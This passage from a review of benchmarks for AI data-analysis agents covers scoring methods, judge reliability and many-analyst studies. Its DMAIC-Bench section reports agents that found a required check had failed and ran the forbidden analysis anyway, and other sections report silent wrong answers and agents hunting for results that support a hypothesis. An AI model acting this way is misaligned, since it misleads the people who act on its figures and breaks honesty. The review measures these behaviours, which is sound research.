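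AgenticDataBench also draws on Stack Overflow. Sun and colleagues used a language model to extract 433 "skills", such as handling missing data, from 6,510 solutions on the forum. For the 242 drafted tasks, they sampled chains of skills that often occur together and had a model invent a task that needs them. These tasks cover a wide range of skills, but may not be ones an analyst would ever set. The 102 tasks from the financial company Ant Group are more realistic in this respect, since its staff chose them from their own work.

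In DSAgentBench, the ability to analyse data is harder to separate from the ability to use a desktop. Rahman and colleagues inspected failed runs by hand and found that 97–98% of the open models' failures came from mishandling the desktop, such as failing to open a terminal. Stronger models more often failed because of mistakes in code or reasoning. A low score may therefore be a poor measure of a model's ability to analyse data. Raising the limit from 15 actions to 50 increased one model's success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%, so the limit doesn't explain the failures.

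### Scores from 2026

Results for DABstep and KramaBench are also available from Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, who tested seven agent programs, including their own, RADAR. These are the highest scores in the three 2026 papers:

| Benchmark | Score | Model and agent program | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABstep | 52.4% (47.1% on hard questions) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in RADAR | September 2026 |
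| KramaBench | 73.8% | GPT-5.6 Luna in RADAR | September 2026 |
| DSAgentBench | 56.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 |
| AgenticDataBench | 48.8% | Kimi-K2.5 in Codex | July 2026 |

Ye's 2026 submission to the DABstep leaderboard scored slightly higher on the hard questions, at 52.4%. The table has no scores from the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what agents can do now. People scored 76.8% on KramaBench and 85.1% on DSAgentBench.

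The percentages are not comparable across rows because the benchmarks score answers differently. AgenticDataBench gives partial credit, such as for the share of correct values in a file, while DABstep marks the whole answer right or wrong. DSAgentBench counts a task as a success only if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit.

On KramaBench, the agent program affected scores even more than the model did. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores ranged from 15.8% for the weakest program to 72.3% for RADAR. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna in RADAR changed the score by only 1.5 points, although the older GPT-4.1 mini scored 46.0%. Yan and colleagues built RADAR and may have tuned it more carefully than the other programs, but even without RADAR, scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from 15.8% to 53.2%.

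### Undelivered answers and silent errors

A final-answer score does not distinguish between an agent that runs out of time and one that gives a wrong figure without warning, which is called a silent error. Users can see when an agent has returned nothing, but they may act on a wrong figure because they don't know it is wrong.

Yan and colleagues counted both kinds of failure on 1,054 tasks from DABstep, KramaBench and a third benchmark, DA-Code. They compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

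| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| No answer delivered | 84 tasks (8.0%) | 24 tasks (2.3%) |
| Silent error | 405 tasks (38.4%) | 289 tasks (27.4%) |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |

DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and 405 of those failures (70%) were silent, so its built-in checking evidently missed many wrong answers that looked normal. The true number of silent errors could be higher, because Yan and colleagues examined only answers that scored zero, which left out partly correct answers that contained mistakes. It could also be lower, because a right answer that a grader wrongly rejected would have counted as a silent error.

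In one example, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying which rows to match, so the computer paired every row of one with every row of the other. The result had 25 rows instead of five, but the join produced no error message.

RADAR looks for such signs while the agent works. It records each operation's inputs and outputs and checks the next operation against them. It would stop the join above before the rows are matched and prompt for a way to pair them. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the actual values. It does this only after listing every value in the column, because a value missing from a short preview might still occur further down.

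With these checks, silent errors caused by faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has produced far too many rows, but it usually can't determine which shops or months a question refers to. The wrong list of fees for Belles_cookbook_store was an error in choosing data, since the agent applied too few conditions when selecting the rules.

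Whether silent errors should change the ranking of agents depends on how much harm they do. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a silent error costs *c*, an agent with a share *a* of right answers and a share *s* of silent errors has an average value of

$$V = a - cs$$

Suppose that one agent always answers and is right half the time. Another is right 45% of the time, silently wrong 10% of the time, and admits failure the rest of the time. The first agent is more accurate, but the second is worth more if a wrong figure does more than an eighth as much harm as a right one does good (*c* > 0.125). Few analysts would put the harm lower than that, unless they check every result anyway.

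### Reports that ignore a failed check

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop or change course when a calculation shouldn't be done. For example, if a measuring device gives very different readings for the same part, a factory can't use those readings to find out why its parts vary. The benchmark is named after a standard routine for improving quality in industry (define, measure, analyse, improve, control), which has explicit rules about the checks that must come before each analysis. One rule allows the analysis to go ahead only if the measuring device accounts for no more than 30% of the variation in the readings and can distinguish at least five levels.

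The benchmark has 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases. Many tasks come in versions that differ only in the data, so a check passes in one version and fails in another. An agent that always continues or always stops therefore gets one of the versions wrong.

Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the data allowed them to continue, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases, an agent calculated the check correctly, reported that it had failed, and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway.

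The 19% comes from a strict rule that counts any forbidden calculation as a mistake, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore asked certified experts in these methods to read a sample of reports without knowing which model had written them. In 17 of the 32 sampled failures at points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, the report asserted a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the failed check had ruled out. In the other 15, the report left out the invalid result or used an alternative the experts accepted.

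After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with a range from 31% to 61%. By the experts' standard, agents were right only 50% of the time at these points and 75% of the time when they should have continued, a gap of 25 percentage points, compared with 73 under the strict rule.

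Telling the agent that a justified stop counts as finishing the task helped some models stop correctly, but also made them stop when they should have continued. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% at points where it should have stopped, and fell from 82% to 67% at points where it should have continued. For 12 of the 13 models, accuracy at the stopping points stayed below 50%.

The rates may not carry over to everyday work in pandas, where there is seldom a written rule for when to stop. They also depend on the instructions. In a small follow-up on genetic data, where the instructions spelled out the rules and their consequences, three models made the right choice at 62 of 72 stopping points. The problem is still relevant to the shorter benchmarks, because DS-1000 and ARCADE have a reference output for every task, so a model never gains by refusing to calculate.

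### Grading reports against written criteria

A question such as why profits fell in one region has no single correct answer. One analyst may compare this year with last year, and another may compare the region with its neighbours. DAComp has 100 open questions of this kind and 110 tasks on building and designing data systems. For each open question, experts listed the requirements and the valid ways to meet each one. An open question has about 13 of these ways and 22 criteria on average, and some of the criteria include numbers that the researchers calculated in advance.

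For each requirement, a language model picks the path that best fits the agent's report and applies only that path's criteria. An agent that compares regions therefore doesn't lose points for not comparing years. About two thirds of the weight is for accuracy, and the rest is for completeness and insight.

These criteria make up 60% of the score. For the other 40%, the judge compares the report's readability, depth and charts with those of five reports that the researchers prepared in advance. If *G*, *S* and *B* are the numbers of comparisons in which the agent's report is better, about the same and worse, this part of the score is

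$$\frac{\max(0,\,G-B)}{G+S+B}$$

A report that beats three of the five, ties with one and loses to one scores (3 - 1)/5 = 0.4. A report that beats two and loses to three scores zero, as does one that loses to all five, so this part can't distinguish a fairly good report from a very bad one.

Lei and colleagues compared several judges with human experts on 300 reports, using more than 7,000 criteria. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. Agreement was 0.91 between two experts and 0.83 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that the benchmark uses. On readability, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.60, and the judge's agreement with them was about the same.

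The high agreement on the criteria is plausible because the experts had already made most of the difficult judgements when they decided what a good answer has to contain. The judge only checks whether the report contains it. The method can still be unfair to a report that takes a valid path nobody thought of. To reduce this risk, Lei and colleagues wrote general criteria for unlisted methods and checked that their listed paths covered the approaches of five different models, though a human analyst might still use an approach that none of the models did.

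GPT-5 had the highest score on these questions in December 2025. It got 50.8% in the paper's main results table, although the text gives the top score as 56.1%.

### Grading by models without a fixed answer

*DSAEval* (2026) gives the judges more freedom. It has 641 problems based on Kaggle notebooks and textbooks. An agent submits a notebook and a report, and two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, grade its reasoning, code and results. The judges have a reference answer but may accept a different method if it is at least as good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of 13 models, with 8.16 out of 10.

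Three doctoral students in data science graded all 641 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The average of the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' consensus and differed from it by 0.36 points on average. The researchers dropped a third judge, Doubao-Seed-1.8, because its scores matched the students' much less closely. The 0.87 may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the judges using the same answers, and it covers only one agent's work. Across the answers of all 13 agents, the two judges' scores differed by 1.0 point on average, which is large compared with the 0.25-point gap between first and second place. Averaging over hundreds of problems removes much of this noise, and the two judges' scores rank the agents in a similar order.

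Judges can cover work that an answer key can't, but results from DAComp partly support critics who say that judges make scores less repeatable. When Lei and colleagues had the same judge grade the same answers eight times, the standard deviation of a model's score was below 0.35 points. But GPT-5's score rose from 56.1% to 63.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge, and to 71.6% with one of the Qwen models. The order of the seven agents stayed the same with four of the five judges, and two agents swapped places with the fifth. Rankings from one paper are therefore fairly reliable, but a score has little meaning without the name of the judge. If a company withdraws the judge model, later researchers would have to regrade the old answers with another judge before comparing them with new ones.

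Language models may also agree with experts least on the judgments that matter most. Peng and colleagues had three models repeat the experts' task of deciding whether a report acted on invalid evidence. The models agreed only moderately with the experts, and they disagreed with one another about how often reports did this. Checking whether a report contains a number from a list is easier than noticing that the report shouldn't have used the number at all, so a model that judges well in DAComp may still miss many of the mistakes in DMAIC-Bench.

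DABstep's grades, by contrast, are easy to repeat but cover only the final answer. A benchmark could combine the methods by having a program check the numbers and people or models grade the rest.

### Whether ranking on short tasks carries over

A direct test would run the same models, with the same agent program, on both DS-1000 and a benchmark such as KramaBench, and compare the two rankings. None of the results above come from such a test, but some provide indirect evidence.

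DABstep's easy questions mostly need a single table and little of the manual. Across the 16 models tested in early 2025, the paper reports a correlation of 49% between scores on the easy and hard questions. Without two weak models that did badly on both, the correlation in the published scores is about 33%. Claude 3.5 Haiku tied for second on the easy questions and came twelfth on the hard ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the lowest on the easy questions and fourth on the hard ones. The easy set has only 72 questions, so some of these differences in rank are due to chance.

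Rankings can also change from one test of whole analyses to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in DSAEval, but in DSAgentBench, where agents operate a desktop, it completed only 9.2% of the tasks, while the much older GPT-4o completed 24.5%. The two models scored almost the same on Nie and colleagues' cleaned set of short questions about data files, so their ability to answer such questions evidently didn't determine how well they could operate a desktop.

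The agent program complicates the question further. Sun and colleagues ran three models in each of four programs, and each model came first in at least one of them:

| Agent program | Qwen3.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 47.1% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| DA-Agent | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Claude Code | 40.9% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| Codex | 39.9% | 48.8% | 31.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last in Codex, largely because it often stopped before producing a solution. With a different program, it ranked first or a close second. The four rankings contradict one another, so a ranking of models on short pandas tasks couldn't have predicted them all. An analyst choosing between models of similar strength would learn more by trying each on a few of her own questions, in the program she intends to use.

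## Comparisons with human analysts and their work

The benchmarks described so far grade what a model or agent produces by itself. An analyst using a model can read the code, correct it and ask again, so a model with a higher score may not save her time. Measuring the time saved requires experiments with people, and the most detailed ones tested general programmers with models that are now old.

### Programmers working with a model

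In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. A control group worked without a model, and everyone else used one of seven models as either a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool. The researchers picked models with clearly different HumanEval scores and assigned people to them at random, except for GPT-4o, which they added later. A model received the task description only if the participant typed it in.

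The control group took 400 seconds per task on average. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model:

| Model | Change in time per task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | +10 seconds | Not given |
| CodeLlama-34B | -64 seconds | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | -78 seconds | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | -60 seconds | 0.10 |

Only the result for GPT-3.5 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. No model significantly changed the number of tasks that people completed.

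Mozannar and colleagues conclude that better benchmark scores increase productivity, but not proportionally. Among the chat assistants, CodeLlama-34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7B, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster than CodeLlama-34B's.

These figures are too imprecise to show whether the gains level off. The 95% range for the 22.8% gain is 2.8% to 38.7%. If the true gain were 2.8%, a proportional gain from the larger step would be about 12.5%, well inside the range for the 8.3% gain (-11.2% to 24.6%). GPT-4o did not save more time than GPT-3.5, which also suggests that the gains level off, but the GPT-4o group wasn't randomly assigned.

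Four of the 17 tasks involved data, and the researchers modelled them on DS-1000. In one, the participant sees a small table and a target table, with no instructions, and has to work out how the target columns were calculated. One column is a running total, another is each value plus one, and a third is the sum of two columns.

People who could use a language model spent 26.3% less time on the data tasks than people without one. They spent 17.1% less time on tasks that involved editing code, and 11.4% more on algorithmic puzzles. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right because one of the five sets of tasks had no data task. In another set, the data task came sixth, and people completed only 3.6 tasks on average, so many of those given that set probably didn't reach it.

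Analysts may also save less time in their own work than the participants did. Participants could submit their code as often as they liked until it passed the tests, so they knew when they had the right result. Analysts have to check their results themselves, which takes time, and they can miss errors.

### Code that fails its tests but still helps

A program that needs only one small correction to work gets no credit on a benchmark. For *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers to rate programs that five models had written for HumanEval problems. The programmers rated each program's accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point, and the effort it would take to fix.

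The programmers rated 75 of the 77 programs that passed their tests as at least somewhat useful, but they also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) this way. One of these failed programs counts even and odd digits and would be correct if it called the absolute-value function.

Ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.94 with how easy a program would be to fix, 0.87 with its perceived accuracy, 0.62 with whether it passed the tests, and only 0.36 with BLEU. Dibia and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.70 with a score that gives full marks to programs that pass and partial credit to those that fail, with more credit when fewer characters differ from the reference solution. Text similarity therefore seems to give some indication of how much work a failed program saves.

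The researchers deliberately chose many problems on which the tests and text similarity disagreed, so the 42% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The programmers also saw the correct solution next to the model's. They might well have rated the row-count program for the `sales` table highly, because replacing `size` with `count` makes it correct. An analyst without the correct solution would see a plausible average for North and have no reason to change anything.

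A newer study is closer to analysts' work, although it is about checking other people's analyses. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well teams assessed whether research in quantitative social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams but had no measurable advantage over teams working without AI.

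### Human teams with the same data

These comparisons mostly assume that a task has one right answer, but when several research teams are given the same data and question, they often reach different conclusions.

In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). In a 2022 study, 73 teams analysed one question about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

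Organisers may have picked such questions because they expected disagreement. To get a more typical sample, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) drew 100 published studies at random from several disciplines. At least five analysts used the original data to re-examine one claim from each study, for a total of 504 re-analyses.

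Only 34% of the re-analyses with a comparable effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, but 74% of all re-analyses reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst supported the original claim. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to match the published result.

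### AI analysts with the same data

Bertran and colleagues ran the same kind of study with agents, using four language models and three datasets, including the soccer data. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but let each agent clean the data and choose a statistical model. They also varied the agents' instructions, from being sceptical of the hypothesis to finding the strongest possible support for it. Another language model then audited the full record of each run.

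Agents given the same data and question reached very different results. On a question about television news and political views, the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that found the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most insistent instructions. The choice of model also affected this share, especially on the soccer data and data from a trial of AI programming tools.

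Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed the audit. The failures were concentrated among agents with instructions to look for support:

| Instruction to the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for supporting evidence | 53% |
| Maximise the support by any means | 57% |

Failure rates ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, so its low failure rate may partly reflect a bias toward its own way of working.

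In this experiment, simply expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made only a modest difference. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from beliefs alone. They told agents to analyse the data rigorously but gave them opposing views, such as support for or opposition to immigration. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

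A likely reason for the difference is that Miao's agents had more chances to search. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The opposing groups had nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap appeared even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

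An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 of these analyses. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of them passed it in 78% of cases. But the experts saw a summary of the chosen method and not the other 99 models, so they couldn't tell how selectively the agent had reported its results. They also agreed only weakly with one another.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) looked for the choices behind such disagreements. They had language models read the code of 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data and group equivalent steps. This produced 317 decision points with 777 options in total. Most decision points were rare, but 17 were both common and contested: at least a quarter of the analyses reached them, and the analysts split substantially over which option to take.

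The exact count of 317 means little, because the last stage of the procedure gave between 281 and 317 on identical input and tends to count near-duplicates separately. The kinds of choices are more informative. An analyst's final verdict was associated with how she calculated the uncertainty of the estimate and how she handled players with no skin-tone rating. Handling missing ratings is ordinary data wrangling and often takes one line of pandas.

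The written reports also left out many of the decisions made in the code. The AI reports mentioned about 64% of them, and the human reports about 53%. This comparison is tentative because the human figures come from only 19 scripts and all the agents used the same model.

### What this means for a single reference output

Suppose that a request leaves *k* choices open and that each one changes the result. If a share *q<sub>i</sub>* of competent analysts would make choice *i* in the same way as the author of the reference solution, and the choices are independent, then the chance that a competent analyst matches the reference is

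$$P(\text{match}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} q_i$$

If an analysis involves three independent choices and a competent analyst has an 80% chance of matching the reference solution on each, the chance of matching it on all three is only 51%. A benchmark that accepts only the reference answer would then fail about half of competent analysts, and a model could raise its score by learning the reference author's habits.

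A benchmark that used published effect sizes as its reference outputs, with a tolerance of 0.05, would reject about two thirds of the independent analysts in the re-analysis study by Aczel and colleagues. Grading only their conclusions would lower that to about a quarter. Some of those rejections would be deserved, because re-analyses can contain mistakes, but so can the published analyses. The risk of rejecting a sound analysis is greatest for benchmarks such as KramaBench and ConDABench, which take many of their questions from published work.

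The main reply is that many routine requests have one correct answer. For example, the number of sales in each region doesn't depend on an analyst's theory of the market. Even in ARCADE, about seven in ten of the sampled requests had a clear expected output when read in context.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, provide good evidence for this reply. They gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data for a large investment fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. One was trading volume, which can reasonably be measured in dollars or in shares. Agents that used dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that used shares found a fall of 4.6%.

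This one choice explained 95% of the variation in the answers about volume. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points across all the agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice. If the request had named the measure, the estimates would therefore have been nearly identical. On a less ambiguous question, about the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI both found a typical fall of 6.2% a year.

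Naming the measure doesn't always prevent disagreement. Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity in advance, but their agents still disagreed because they adjusted for different variables and handled uncertainty differently. Naming the measure works best for requests to describe the data, such as a count, an average or a reshaped table, and much less well for questions about whether one thing affects another. Most tasks in DS-1000, ExeDS and ARCADE are descriptive, so the many-analyst studies give less reason to doubt scores on these benchmarks than scores for open-ended research.

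Using a majority vote among models as the reference wouldn't remove the problem. In a follow-up test by Gao and Xiao, 34 of 35 OpenAI agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of 150 Claude agents. The majority answer would be that volume rose if only the Claude agents voted, but probably that it fell if only the OpenAI agents did.

Letting agents read one another's work doesn't help much either. After seeing the five top-rated reports, 87% of the Claude agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A better solution is to name the measure in the request, or to accept either measure if the agent says which one it used.

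### Finding the cause of a fall in sales

An exploratory question can also have a definite answer if the researchers create the data themselves. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which some producers deliver poor-quality goods. The data doesn't label these goods, so an agent has to trace deliveries through a wholesaler to the shops, connect them with later falls in demand, and list the supplier-product combinations responsible.

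The researchers, most of them at the company deepsense.ai, tested 15 configurations of eight models. Each configuration attempted the task 20 times, five times in each of four versions. The simulation supplies the correct list of combinations, so no human judges took part. The score is the number of correct combinations the agent found, divided by the number of distinct combinations on the agent's list and the correct list together. If four combinations are to blame and the agent names three of them plus one that is not, it scores 3/5 = 0.6.

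To reward consistency, Łabędzki and colleagues also calculated what they call business utility:

$$U = m\,e^{-2.25\,CV^{0.88}}$$

Here *m* is the mean score, and *CV* is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. A model that gives the same score every time keeps its mean, and a less consistent one loses part of it. These are some of the results, averaged over the four versions:

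| Model and reasoning effort | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The mean score across all 300 runs was only 0.36. Making the instructions clearer hardly changed it, while weakening the signal in the data lowered it from 0.41 to 0.23. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 did far better but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse. For most configurations, the larger problem was that results varied widely across repeated runs on the same version, although some runs were perfect.

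The mean and the spread are more useful than the combined figure, business utility. The constants in its formula come from a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and nobody has checked them against what managers want. The formula can also rank models perversely. A model that scores 1.0 in four runs and 0.5 in the fifth has a business utility of 0.49, while a model that scores 0.5 every time gets 0.50 and ranks higher, even though it doesn't beat the first model in any run.

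The study doesn't show whether an agent is good enough to replace an analyst. No analysts attempted the task, so it is unknown how often they would find all the faulty suppliers or how much their answers would vary.

The Remote Labor Index compares agents directly with professionals, although on paid freelance work in general. Agents attempt real projects, and the score is the share of projects on which their result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is a large improvement in a little over a year, but an overall score can't show how often an agent would match a professional data analyst.
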